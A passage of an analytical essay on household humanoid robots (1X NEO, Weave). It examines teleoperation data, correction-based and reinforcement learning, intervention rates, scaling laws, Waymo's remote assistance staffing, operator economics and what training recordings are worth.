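But an operator who comes back to the same house remembers where things are kept. Suppose a customer wants the mugs put away, and the operator knows from last week that they go behind the left-hand door. The operator opens that door at once, and the customer is satisfied. The recording shows a hand going to one of several identical doors for no visible reason, like the demonstrations by operators who already knew where the block was. A better demonstration for training would show the operator opening the wrong door first or looking through the glass, which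 takes longer. If the customer sends a note about the mugs, the company has to store it with the video and give it to the policy in training, or the policy can't learn why the operator chose that door.

Households also want different things. For example, one may hang up its tea towels and another may fold them. A policy trained to minimise squared error, without information about which household it is in, will tend towards the average of the two movements, which would suit neither household. More advanced policies can represent both movements but still lack that information. Customers' preferences are part of the variety that 1X pays for, but they are useful only if the company records whose preference each demonstration follows.

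A session that takes a third longer than it should is acceptable service for a customer who is out, and the company may never hear about it, but every robot trained on that session will be slower.

Staffing makes this worse at the start. If the first 10,000 robots needed constant help, 1X would have to hire thousands of people at about the same time, most of them beginners. If they improve as AgiBot's operators did, they will take over a month to reach a good pace, while robots keep arriving in new homes. An eight-hour shift is about 25 times as long as people can wear a headset, on average, before they feel discomfort, so the company would have to rotate operators often or move them to screens. Screens would spare them the discomfort, but they could no longer turn the robot's head by turning their own.

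Better tools can prevent some of the damage. With the system in *Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2025), an operator can hand an awkward part of the task to a ready-made movement that the robot performs by itself, and the policy learns when to trigger it. Demonstrations made this way led to better policies in the paper's comparisons. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) proposes to assess each recording as soon as it ends and tell the operator what to improve. That suits a training centre, where the operator can repeat the task at once, better than a home, where the task is already done.

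The company can also discard bad recordings, because it would have so many. Even if it kept only a quarter of what 10,000 robots would record under full teleoperation, two days would yield almost as many hours as Ye and colleagues pooled. But it is hard to know which recordings to discard. COBALT's rule would remove the demonstrations in which the robot travelled farthest. In real homes, those would include large kitchens, cluttered floors and every time the operator stopped to look for something, so the rule would discard the variety that the company went into homes to find. The rule makes sense only for comparing recordings of the same chore in the same home, and a household might produce just a few of those before somebody moves the furniture.

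A rival whose model needs only a few demonstrations of each new task, as GR00T 2 does, can collect them more easily. One skilled operator could record them with every cue in view of the cameras and no customer waiting. Recordings of thousands of hours of ordinary housework are a poor substitute for these demonstrations. They are more useful for the earlier, broad training, which depends on variety.

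A company with robots in homes could try to get both kinds of data. After putting the mugs away, the operator could take them out and do the job again, this time looking before reaching and avoiding detours. The company would have to pay for this second session, which the customer didn't order, and would need the customer's permission to use the robot and the kitchen for its own purposes.

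## How far the need for human help falls

A robot could learn much of what operators record in customers' homes more cheaply elsewhere. Recordings of an operator rescuing a robot are more valuable because they begin with a mistake the robot has just made. 1X and Weave expect their robots to learn from these rescues until they seldom need one. If rescues stay common, the companies will still need remote operators.

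### Learning from corrections

Training on corrections derives from Ross and colleagues' DAgger algorithm, which requires an expert to supply the right action without full control of the machine. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that this can be unsafe, and that people supply worse actions when the machine seems to lag behind their commands. In their version, human-gated DAgger, the machine acts until a person watching it decides to take over. The person then takes full control, corrects the mistake and hands control back. Human-gated DAgger outperformed the original algorithm and behavioural cloning on a simulated and a real driving task.

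*DeMaVLA* (2026) describes the same routine for a robot that folds cloth. The system saves the operator's actions only while the operator has control. After each round, the developers add the new corrections to all the earlier data and train the policy again. Interventions become rarer as the policy improves, so the developers can judge from their frequency whether another round is worthwhile.

Corrections help because they teach a robot to recover from its mistakes. A robot that has learned to regrip a dropped sleeve loses only a few seconds, so the total time it loses to mistakes grows in proportion to the length of the chore rather than to the square of that length.

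Robots can improve quickly when people correct them. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), a robot that had learned from people's own movements got through an average of 7% of two tasks, folding a box and hanging up a jacket. After one round of corrections it got through 51%, and after two rounds 80%. Training on the whole of each corrected run worked better than training on the corrections alone, which gave 70%. *DexHiL* (2026) reports that giving corrections extra weight also helps. After three rounds, a robot hand pulled out a tissue in 19 of 20 attempts with the extra weight and 16 of 20 without it, though chance could explain much of the difference.

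The method works less well when the corrections are poor. According to *ROVE* (2026), taking over a humanoid smoothly is hard because the operator has to control its whole body and many-fingered hands. The recordings therefore contain hesitation and mistakes, which the policy can copy. NEO's operators will face the same difficulty.

Corrections also teach a robot mainly about situations similar to those in which they were made. *OopsieRecover* (2026) notes that the usual methods need enough corrections in similar states before the robot can generalize from them. It proposes having an AI model guess the reason for each correction and turn it into a rule that guides the policy in other situations without retraining. If that works widely, a company will need fewer corrections for each kind of mistake.

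In human-gated training, the intervention share understates the operator's work, because somebody has to watch the robot to know when to take over. An operator who corrects it for three minutes in an hour may still be occupied for the whole hour. One person can serve many robots only if the robots can detect when they need help and request it. *UniIntervene* (2026) trains a program to intervene in a person's place. In tabletop tests with one type of robot, this reduced the supervision needed, but people still had to deal with failures that were rare, unsafe or unfamiliar.

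### Learning from success and failure

Corrections can repair large mistakes, but they seldom make a robot faster. Taking over interrupts the work, and even skilled operators correct inconsistently. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) give these reasons in *π∗0.6* for adding reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves by learning which of its own attempts went well. Their method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, corrections and the robot's unaided attempts. They developed it at Physical Intelligence, starting from π0.6, the successor to π0.5.

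The robot first learns a task from demonstrations. It then attempts the task hundreds of times, sometimes with an operator ready to correct it, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure. An attempt loses one point at every time step except the last, where it loses nothing if it succeeded and many points if it failed. A quick success therefore scores best.

A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the camera images how many points the rest of the attempt will bring. When things are going well, its prediction is minus the number of moments left until the task is done. The researchers use it to calculate the advantage of what the robot did over the next N moments:

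advantage = points over the next N moments + value afterwards − value now

Suppose the value is −100, meaning the robot is expected to need 100 more moments. Ten moments later it has lost 10 points. If the value is now −80, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = +10, because the robot is ten moments ahead of the estimate. If it has instead dropped the shirt and the value is −130, the advantage is −40.

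This calculation can trace a failure to its cause. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of a portafilter, the handled part of an espresso machine that holds the coffee. A robot that grasps it at the wrong angle may not fail until it tries to insert the portafilter. The output of a good value function drops at the grasp, so the training program marks the grasp as the mistake.

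The program compares each action's advantage with a threshold for the task and adds the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the action. The policy learns from all the actions and their labels. When the robot works, its instructions always include the positive label, so it produces the kind of movement that went better than usual. The developers can then collect more attempts and repeat the process.

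RECAP labels every correction positive because it assumes that experts correct well. The findings in *ROVE* suggest that this assumption would hold less well for a humanoid than for the two fixed arms that Amin and colleagues used.

Compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations of the task, RECAP more than doubled throughput (successful completions per hour) in making espresso and folding varied laundry, and cut failures roughly in half. Its success rate exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry, which was tested on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items.

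| Task | Attempts in each of two rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 without corrections | Over 90% success after one round, and 50% more throughput after two |
| Assembling boxes | 600 without corrections, 360 with them | About 90% success at folding and at labelling, and double the throughput |
| One T-shirt, collar facing up | 600 without corrections | 97% success |

Physical Intelligence ran these tests itself, and its raters decided what counted as success. The tests had time limits, such as 200 seconds for a T-shirt. Most box-assembly failures happened because time ran out, which might not have mattered to a customer who was out of the house. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

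Two of the three experiments in the table used no corrections, but operators still had to give the original demonstrations, and people had to judge every attempt and set up the next one. A business could skip some of the setup, because its customers supply a new shirt each time. It could not easily avoid the judging, because the training depends on someone saying whether the shirt was folded properly.

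### Results from a laundromat and a warehouse

Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two companies that use π0.6 for paid work. Weave, the maker of Isaac 0, tested π0.6 in a San Francisco laundromat, where remote staff intervene until each garment is presentable. A version pre-trained partly on recordings from Weave's own robots needed 50% fewer interventions per full load than a version pre-trained without them, and had 42% fewer repeated missed grasps.

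This is the most direct evidence that the data flywheel works. But the robots did only one chore, and the account does not give the number of loads compared. The halving is also hard to interpret without the starting number, since a drop from 12 interventions per load to six would still require an operator to step in several times.

According to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), Physical Intelligence co-founder Sergey Levine said that the laundry robot worked autonomously 92% of the time. Weave counts autonomy as a share of total time, so the intervention share would be about 8%. In *The Wall Street Journal*'s test of NEO, the intervention share was 100%, but NEO was attempting several chores.

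The second company, Ultra, has robots that pack online orders in warehouses. It reported a full shift at 96.4% autonomy but did not define the term. RoboHorizon gives the robots' speed as 165 items an hour, or 1,320 in eight hours. If the 96.4% is a share of time, operators were helping for 17 minutes of the shift. If it is a share of items, about 48 needed help, which at one minute each would have taken 10% of the shift. Telexistence's 4% failure figure is ambiguous in the same way.

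Weave and Ultra both measured their own robots, and Physical Intelligence published the results to promote its model. Ultra's figure comes from one filmed shift, which may have been better than average. Both companies still employ remote staff. Ultra said the benefit to them was less fatigue, but did not say it needed fewer of them.

### New tasks and new robots

A robot that folds laundry well will still need help when its owner asks for a different task. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes one general model that matched the success rates of specialist models trained with RECAP, sometimes with higher throughput. The general model learned partly from the specialist models' attempts.

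During training, π0.7 also received notes on the speed and quality of each recording, so the developers could include poor recordings without teaching the robot to work poorly. Such notes could make slow sessions in customers' homes less harmful as training examples, though a person or program would have to add them.

The researchers then asked the robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which they had collected no demonstrations. It made a few false starts and did only part of the task. It did much better when a person gave it spoken-style instructions for each step, without steering it. After several such sessions, the researchers trained another part of the system to produce the instructions, and the robot could work without the person.

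If this works for many chores, remote operators could advise robots instead of teleoperating them. An operator who types "pull out the basket" needs no headset. But such coaching works only if the robot can already make the necessary movements, such as gripping the handle.

Physical Intelligence also tried π0.7 on a pair of heavy industrial arms that were not in its laundry recordings. The model succeeded at folding shirts about as often as expert operators did when they first used the same arms, although the operators had an average of 375 hours of experience on other equipment. A person who takes over an unfamiliar robot may therefore be no more likely to succeed than its policy, at least until they have practised on it.

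*GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* covers a wider range of new tasks. Generalist, a robotics company that trains mainly on recordings from wearable devices, tested its model on ten short tasks such as opening a jar. The model succeeded 59% of the time after a single demonstration of a few seconds, and 83% after training on five minutes of data for each task. Generalist calls these rates modest. At 83% per task, a robot would finish a chore made up of ten such tasks without a failure only 16% of the time.

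In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a test version of the Pi API, a paid service through which other companies can use its latest models. According to Sacra, developers upload data from their own robots and fine-tune a model on computers that Physical Intelligence manages. Customers still have to adapt the model to their robot and task, but it gives smaller companies a good starting point and makes it less likely that a company will need a large fleet of its own to begin.

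### Why the last failures are the hardest to remove

If a chore has 50 steps and a robot succeeds at each one 99% of the time, it completes the whole chore without a failure about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Raising the success rate to 99.9% a step, which means removing nine out of ten of the remaining failures, increases that to 95%. These figures assume that failures are independent and that the robot never recovers by itself. A robot that noticed and fixed nine out of ten of its mistakes would get the same improvement without making fewer of them.

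The intervention share can make such a robot look much better. BitRobot's annotators marked a step about every 12 seconds, so a 50-step chore would take about ten minutes. With 99% success a step, the robot fails once in every two chores on average. If a remote operator needs a minute to deal with each failure, the intervention share is about 5%. A company could accurately advertise the robot as 95% autonomous, although it needs help in about two chores out of five, some of them more than once.

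The amount of data needed to reduce the intervention share depends on how quickly learning slows down. One possible assumption is that the share falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data. Cutting it from 30% to 4%, a factor of 7.5, would then take 7.5², or about 56, times as much data. Cutting it further to 1% would multiply the data needed by another 16.

The robot time required could rise even faster if the company learned only from interventions, which become rarer as the robot improves. It would then grow with the cube of the reduction, or about 420-fold. Learning from successful unaided work, as RECAP does, would avoid much of this slowdown.

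The best test of the square-root assumption comes from Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*. They trained more than 100 policies in simulation by behavioural cloning, varying the number of demonstrations and the precision that the task required. The failure rate fell as a power of the number of demonstrations:

failure rate ∝ N⁻ᵃ

Here N is the number of demonstrations, and a would be 0.5 under a square-root law. The researchers found values of a from 0.06 to 0.72. The table shows, for some of these values, how much more data it would take to cut failures from 30% to 4%.

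| Simulated task | Size of gap or base | Value of a | Increase in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a peg into a hole | 10 mm clearance | 0.72 | 16 times |
| Putting a peg into a hole | 6 mm clearance | 0.49 | 61 times |
| Putting a peg into a hole | 5 mm clearance | 0.35 | about 320 times |
| Putting a peg into a hole | 4 mm clearance | 0.19 | about 40,000 times |
| Stacking narrow blocks | 10 mm half-width | 0.26 | about 2,300 times |

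The square root is therefore a reasonable guess for some tasks but far too optimistic for others. The largest figures are better read as a sign that more of the same data will not be enough, since the experiments covered roughly 200 to 2,000 demonstrations. Much housework allows errors larger than 4 mm, but plugging in a charger or putting a key in a lock does not.

Xu and colleagues also found ways to improve the curve itself. They estimated that the finest clearance a system could reach on the peg task, with any amount of data, was 2.35 mm. Removing the robot's wrist camera worsened this limit to 3.85 mm. Replacing cautious demonstrations, in which the simulated expert realigned the peg at the hole, with direct ones improved it to 1.27 mm. The direct expert succeeded only about half the time, against 98% for the cautious one, but the researchers kept only its successes. They did not test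 DAgger or reinforcement learning, which might follow different curves.

In *SuperSuit* (2026), a real robot's failure rate fell slightly faster than a square-root law predicts. The robot learned to stack crates from teleoperated demonstrations, and succeeded in 4 of 20 attempts after 60 demonstrations, 8 after 110, 12 after 210 and 15 after 410. Between 60 and 410 demonstrations, failures fell by a factor of 3.2, compared with 2.6 under a square-root law. A quarter of attempts still failed at the end, so the experiment stopped just as it reached the failure rates that matter here. Collecting 410 demonstrations took about 31 hours. If the same trend continued, reaching a 4% failure rate on this one task in one place would take roughly 600 hours, or about 1,200 under a square-root law.

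Generalist has published a scaling law from much larger amounts of data. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* uses the formula:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the number of recorded movements used in pre-training, D_c and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks, and L is the error in predicting the next action. The text gives no value for α. More importantly, the formula predicts how closely the model matches a person's movements, and Xu and colleagues found that this kind of error does not reliably indicate whether a robot completes its task. A company therefore could not work out how many operators to hire from even an accurate forecast of L.

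Generalist's later results suggest that the amount of data is only part of the explanation. GEN-0 had learned from 270,000 hours of recordings in November 2025, and its successor GEN-1 from more than 500,000 by the following April. Under a square-root law, failures would have fallen by about a quarter. But Generalist reported that average success on a group of simple tasks rose from 64% to 99%, so failures fell from 36% to 1%. Each task needed only about an hour of robot data. The company also changed its training methods, added reinforcement learning and improved how the model runs, and these changes probably account for most of the gain.

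GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row without intervention and packed more than 1,800 blocks. These tasks were simple and repetitive, and Generalist acknowledges that some other tasks did not reach 99%. Still, given these results, the calculation of 56 times as much data seems too pessimistic for a robot that does the same thing all day.

In homes, the remaining failures are likely to vary widely. A jammed drawer, a wet dog on the sofa and a shirt with a pin in it may each be rare, but together such problems can cause most of the calls for help. The strongest argument for putting robots in customers' homes is that a problem one household has once a year would occur about 27 times a day among 10,000 households. If corrections carry over only to similar situations, a laboratory is unlikely to collect enough of them. If a method such as the one in *OopsieRecover* generalises well, a large fleet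 will have less of an advantage.

### Seventy people for 3,000 robotaxis

Robotaxis show how far the need for human help can fall when many machines of one type do the same job. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The agents only give advice. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that about half of them are in the Philippines. The others, in Arizona and Michigan, include a team that handles collisions and other complicated events.

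Only some of those 43 cars were driving at once. The fleet covered about four million miles a week. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, about 1,200 cars would be moving at any moment, or 17 for each agent. That is close to the 20 robots per operator that Telexistence's staffing in Manila implies. If every agent had been busy helping cars all the time, cars would have been receiving help for about 6% of their driving time. The true share is probably much lower, because agents are sometimes idle and also do other work, such as checking whether a car is clean.

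Waymo has not published how often its cars need human help. Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote staff help their vehicles, and all seven refused to say. The truck company Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo called the figures trade secrets, but said that requests per mile had fallen significantly and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. Markey's office argues that this secrecy hides how autonomous the vehicles really are. Waymo's staffing figures rule out constant help, but they don't show whether requests are still falling.

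Markey's office also objects to Waymo's overseas staff, who hold Philippine rather than American driving licences. Waymo reported a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The office takes the difference as evidence that distance matters. Waymo replies that its cars keep driving safely until an answer arrives, and that staff take several seconds to answer anyway. The extra tenth of a second adds little to the time it takes to give advice, but a half-second round trip to the Philippines would slow teleoperation considerably.

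The comparison with housework fails because household robots often need a different kind of help. A car that requests advice can already steer and brake. It needs a person only to interpret something, such as an unusual road closure, so a few seconds of an agent's time may be enough. A household robot often fails because it cannot make the required movement. Telling it that the duvet has twisted inside its cover will not help if it cannot untwist it. An operator has to take control of its hands, which takes longer, so each operator can serve fewer robots. The kind of coaching that worked for π0.7 might narrow the gap, but only for movements the robot has already mastered.

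Waymo also had far more experience of its one task. By February 2026 it had published safety results for 127 million miles without a driver, which at 20 miles an hour is more than six million hours. That is about 12 times the data behind GEN-1, which covers a wide variety of tasks. Waymo chooses the cities where it operates, while a household robot has to work in whatever home its buyer has. Even with that experience, Waymo still needed 70 people on duty.

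Cars also have clearer signs of trouble. A blocked lane or a lost connection can trigger a request for help, and a car that cannot continue can usually pull over. A household robot that puts a wool jumper in a hot wash may detect nothing wrong and so not request help. Either a person watches the robot work, which uses up the time autonomy was supposed to save, or the owner discovers the mistake when the wash is done.

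## What an hour of robot housework costs

Whether a company can afford a given intervention share depends on what its operators earn, what the robot costs and how fast it works. One formula combines these:

cost per hour of human-equivalent work = (h + m + w × s) / v

An hour of human-equivalent work is what a person working by hand gets done in an hour. The terms are:

- h, the hardware cost per working hour, which is the robot's price divided by the hours it will work in its lifetime
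- m, the upkeep per working hour, such as repairs, electricity and computing
- w, the full cost of an hour of an operator's time, including payroll taxes, benefits and a desk as well as pay
- s, the intervention share
- v, the robot's speed relative to a person, which is 0.5 if it takes two hours over one hour's work

1X does not publish its costs, so the example below takes most of its assumptions from Live in the Future's *A $20,000 Home Robot Sold 10,000 Units in Five Days*. A NEO costs $20,000 and works four hours a day for five years, or 7,300 hours, so the hardware costs $2.74 an hour. An operator costs $25 an hour. The article's intervention share of 30% is a guess based on a reviewer's remark that an update had made interventions rarer. The article does not account for the robot's slowness, so the example assumes that it works at half human speed. The example also assumes zero upkeep,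 for lack of figures.

With full teleoperation, the formula gives ($2.74 + $25) / 0.5, or about $55. The table also includes two cheaper operator rates, $1.80, which is the top of the pay range in Manila, and $5, which is a guess at what such an operator costs including office, equipment and managers.

| Intervention share | Operator at $25 | Operator at $5 | Operator at $1.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
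| 100% | $55 | $15.50 | $9.10 |
| 30% | $20 | $8.50 | $6.60 |
| 4% | $7.50 | $5.90 | $5.60 |

The $25 figure is probably low for the United States. Robotics Center's *Why Cost Transparency Matters*, a vendor's guide, puts the wage of operators who work from home in virtual reality at $20 to $30 an hour and adds 30% to 40% for benefits, taxes and similar costs, for a total of $26 to $42. An American advert on OpenTrain AI offered $30 to $55 an hour for an entry-level, part-time contractor. At $34 an hour, full teleoperation would cost $73 per human-equivalent hour, but the cost at a 4% teleoperation share would rise only to about $8.

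The cost in every row depends on the robot's speed, because the other figures are divided by it. If the robot worked at only a third of human speed, as newcomers did with Rayyan and colleagues' phone controller, full teleoperation would cost $83.

Hours of use matter most for a nearly autonomous robot. Using a robot two hours a day instead of four doubles its hardware cost per hour, which adds about $5.50 to every figure in the table. That raises the cost of full teleoperation with American operators by only a tenth, but it raises the cost at a 4% teleoperation share from $7.50 to $13. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), no humanoid maker publishes hours per robot, uptime or the share of tasks that need a person.

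### Compared with a cleaner

The median American cleaner earned $17.07 an hour in May 2025, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*. The lowest-paid tenth earned $13.29 or less, and the highest-paid tenth $23.35 or more. These figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which leaves out private households and the self-employed, so they mostly describe people who clean hotels, hospitals and offices. Pay in homes seems similar. In a survey of Spanish-speaking domestic workers by the National Domestic Workers Alliance (2025), the most common pay was $15 to $19 an hour.

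The survey also excludes the employer's benefit costs, which the $25 for an operator is supposed to include. With the same 30% to 40% added, a cleaner costs an employer $22 to $24 an hour. A NEO with American operators would match that at an intervention share of about a third, and the $17.07 wage alone at 23%. A household that hires a cleaner privately may pay far more. Live in the Future puts the going rate in the San Francisco Bay Area at $35 to $50, which a robot could undercut even if operators controlled it more than half the time.

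Cleaners' wages have been rising, which makes it easier for robots to compete on cost. The median wage was $13.84 in May 2021, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and it grew by 23% over the next four years. At the 2021 wage, the robot would have needed a share of 17% or less to match a cleaner's cost. But operators' pay will probably also rise if companies hire them in the same country.

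Japan is a harder market, because its cleaners earn much less. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare found that part-time workers in all jobs averaged 1,518 yen an hour in 2025. The ministry's reference list of pay by occupation for fiscal 2026 gives 1,229 yen for a newly hired building cleaner, before adjustments, and an adjusted 1,436 yen for one with ten years' experience. At 150 yen to the dollar, that is $8.20 and $9.60. The Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism uses a higher rate to price government cleaning contracts, 15,350 yen a day in fiscal 2025, or about $12.80 an hour for an eight-hour day. That rate rose 9.8% in one year.

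An American-operated NEO would have to cut its intervention share to between 5% and 8% to match those hourly wages. Even with operators in Manila at $5 an hour, full teleoperation costs $15.50, more than any of the Japanese figures, and the robot matches the cost of a new cleaner only when the intervention share falls to around 30%. In Japan a robot therefore needs both cheap operators and a good deal of autonomy, the combination that Telexistence uses in its shops.

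All these comparisons favor the robot because they assume that it does the work as well as a person and that the home has four hours of suitable work for it every day. A human cleaner also scrubs the bath, climbs the stairs and comes only when there is something to do.

### What $499 a month pays for

NEO's price had not changed by July 2026, according to *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026). The subscription brings in $5,988 a year. Setting aside $4,000 a year for the hardware leaves $1,988, which buys about 80 hours of an operator's time at $25 an hour, or 13 minutes a day. At the pace of *The Wall Street Journal*'s test, an operator could fold six shirts in that time.

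1X would lose money on any subscriber whose robot needed more than thirteen minutes of help a day, about 5% of a four-hour working day. If operators helped for 30% of the working day, they would cost $10,950 a year per robot, nearly twice the subscription fee. Live in the Future calculates that this would come to $109.5 million a year for 10,000 robots.

The hardware may cost 1X much less than the $20,000 retail price. If a NEO costs $10,000 to build, the subscription fee pays for 26 minutes of operator help a day. Selling the robot outright would leave a $10,000 margin, enough for 400 operator hours, or 13 minutes a day over five years. With operators in Manila at $5 an hour, the subscription would pay for 65 minutes a day even if the hardware cost the full $20,000.

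Over five years, operators at a 5% share cost $9,125, or 46% of the robot's price. Keeping their cost to a tenth of the price would take a share of about 1%. Live in the Future estimates that a share of about 5% would be enough, but it compares one year of operator costs with a price the customer pays once.

Weave can afford more remote help. Spread over five years, a $7,999 Isaac 1 costs $1,600 a year. At $449 a month, the annual fee is $5,388, which leaves $3,788, enough for 25 minutes of help a day. With Isaac 0, the laundry robot, remote staff step in for only five to ten seconds at a time, according to Sacra's *Hidden Labor Costs at Weave Robotics*. If each call took a full minute, including the time to see what had gone wrong, Weave could afford 25 a day.

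A NEO that works four hours a day at half human speed does about 61 hours of human-equivalent work a month, so the $499 monthly fee comes to $8.20 per hour of that work. The same $499 would pay a cleaner on the median wage for 29 hours. The robot is therefore cheaper only for households that use it for almost two hours a day or more, or at least 50 minutes a day if the alternative is a cleaner who charges $40 an hour. The households that benefit from the subscription are thus the ones that use the most operator time.

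Business customers may pay far more. Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid for warehouses, told investors that one robot might bring in about $500,000 over five years, according to Nexithon Technologies. A NEO subscription brings in about $30,000 over the same period. Agility's figure was only an illustration, and the logistics company GXO, its best-known customer, has yet to earn a return on its humanoids. But $100,000 a year would cover the cost of a full-time American operator, with nearly half left over.

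### Why an operator serves fewer robots than the average suggests

The cost formula assumes that the company pays operators only while they are helping. If each robot needs help 4% of the time, one operator could then serve 25 robots. In practice, robots need help at irregular times, and the company also pays operators while they wait.

Call centres have long used a formula called Erlang C to work out how many staff they need, and *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) applies it to remote operators of self-driving cars. It starts from the load A, the number of calls an hour divided by the number that one operator can handle in an hour. Suppose 100 robots are at work, each has a 4% share and each call lasts five minutes. They make 48 calls an hour, an operator can take 12, and A is 4. The load is the average number of operators who are busy. With c operators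 on duty, where c is greater than A, the chance that a call has to wait is:

P(wait) = X / (X + Y)

X = (Aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − A)

Y = 1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!

For ten robots, the load is 0.4. With two operators, X is 0.1 and Y is 1.4, so P(wait) is 0.1 / 1.5, or about 7%. With one operator, 40% of calls would wait.

Four operators could not keep up with 100 robots, because they could never make up idle time and the queue would keep growing. With five operators, 55% of calls wait. With six, 28% wait, with seven 14% and with eight 6%. The next table shows how many operators keep the share of calls that wait at 6% or 7% for fleets of different sizes. The last column is the cost per human-equivalent hour at $25 an operator, including idle operators.

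| Robots at work | Operators busy on average | Operators on duty | Robots per operator | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 2 | 5 | $15.50 |
| 100 | 4 | 8 | 12.5 | $9.50 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 51 | 20 | $8.00 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 434 | 23 | $7.70 |

Random peaks and lulls in demand for operators cancel out in a large fleet, so a large company can staff closer to the average than a small one can. This gives the company with the most robots a cost advantage unrelated to its software. The advantage depends on sending every call to one shared group, which *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) treats as turning many queues into one. Ten separate teams, each looking after ten robots, would need 20 people to do what a shared group of eight could do. A company that gave each household a few familiar operators, or divided its staff by language, would lose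 some of the benefit.

Erlang C assumes that call lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which very short calls are common. The 2021 paper notes that this is unrealistic because helping a machine almost always takes some time. The assumption that calls are independent is a more serious weakness, because a faulty software update could stop thousands of robots in the same minute. The 2024 paper calculates that 19,072 operators working in shifts could handle routine requests from automated vehicles nationwide, at one five-minute call per 397 hours of driving, but an emergency that produced 147,000 requests at once would overwhelm them.

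*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) gives a more hopeful estimate for such clusters. It calculates how many operators a fleet of self-driving cars would need to run short of them only one time in a thousand. Even in the most extreme case tested, with a batch size of 500, a fleet of 1,000 cars needed no more than one operator per car. That is reassuring for safety, but needing that many operators would make a home robot uneconomical.

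In much housework, a robot can wait for an operator without much harm. While it waits, the company loses the use of hardware that costs $2.74 an hour, whereas an idle operator costs nine times as much. On those figures, five operators are the cheapest arrangement for 100 robots. They cost $125 an hour and the two or so robots waiting at any moment add $6, while eight operators would cost $200. The average call would wait just under three minutes. That delay is fine for a shirt on a table, but the extra operators are worth paying for if the robot might be holding a hot pan or blocking a doorway.

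*Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) takes this to its limit. In its system for collecting demonstrations, robot arms do the easy parts of a task by themselves and then queue for one person, who is always busy. The number of robots has to be at least:

N ≥ 1 + R_H / R_T

R_H is the rate at which the person finishes the parts that need a human, and R_T is the rate at which one robot reaches them. The 1 is the robot that the person is controlling. A household robot that works for two hours and then needs five minutes of help gives a ratio of R_H to R_T of 24, so N is 25, the same as the simple average. A company can therefore reach 25 robots per operator if it lets robots stand idle until the operator is free.

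Staffing also depends on when customers want their chores done. Suppose a company has 600 robots that each work four hours a day. If every household wants its chores done in the same four hours, the load is 24 and the company needs 33 people on duty, who are idle for the rest of an eight-hour shift. If half the robots are in a region whose busy hours begin when the others' end, 19 people can serve both halves in one shift. Spreading the same number of robots across several time zones therefore reduces staffing costs. 1X is starting mainly in the United States, where mainland time zones differ by at most three hours.

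Scheduled sessions, such as those in 1X's Expert Mode, remove most of the need for spare operators. Four operators' worth of booked work takes four operators, plus cover for breaks, and they could also answer unexpected calls between bookings. But booked sessions are usually fully teleoperated, which costs $55 per human-equivalent hour, and good scheduling only keeps that cost from rising.

### What the recordings are worth

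A company may choose to lose money on its service if the recordings are worth more than the loss. With a robot that works four hours a day, a $499 subscription brings in $4.10 per working hour, of which $2.74 goes on hardware. The remaining $1.36 has to pay the operators. Each hour an operator spends in control therefore loses:

loss per operator hour = $25 − $1.36 / s

The loss is about $24 under full teleoperation and about $20 at a 30% share. It disappears at 5.4%, the break-even point from the fee test. If only part of the recording is good enough for training, that part has to be worth enough to cover the whole loss. If a quarter is usable, a usable hour under full teleoperation would have to be worth about $95.

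This can be compared with a market price, at least in China, where robot data sold for 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour in July 2026 (about $70 to $140 at seven yuan to the dollar), according to insidecm's *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*. American collection costs seem to be in the same range or a little higher. Robotics Center's *State of Robotics 2025* (2025) gives an average of about $200 an hour in early 2025 and less than $136 for the leading companies by the fourth quarter. But the vendor dates its report March 2025, so the fourth-quarter figure can hardly be a measurement.

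At Chinese prices, the subsidy would pay for itself under full teleoperation if between a sixth and a third of what operators recorded were usable. Data factories get a much smaller share of usable data from a shift. At one of AgiBot's stations, a collector recorded about 200 clips a day. If those clips averaged 10.7 seconds, as in a dataset the company published, that makes 36 minutes of data, or less than a tenth of a shift. Collectors spend much of the rest rearranging objects and repeating failed takes. Operators in homes have no scenes to reset, so their yield should be higher, though nobody has published a figure. At a yield of 8%, a usable hour would have to be worth about $300 for the subsidy to pay for itself.

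The Chinese price may not last either. Insidecm estimates that an hour of usable data costs 740 to 890 yuan at the pace of that station, before annotation, rent and quality checks. This covers the collector's wage of 21 to 26 yuan an hour and the depreciation of a robot that costs about 308,000 yuan. The output of the whole building suggests that the average robot was far less busy, which would raise the cost to between 3,990 and 4,800 yuan, but the building's figures come from press reports and could be too low. Most buyers of such robots are public bodies, so sellers may be able to charge less for the data than it costs to produce for as long as governments pay for the equipment.

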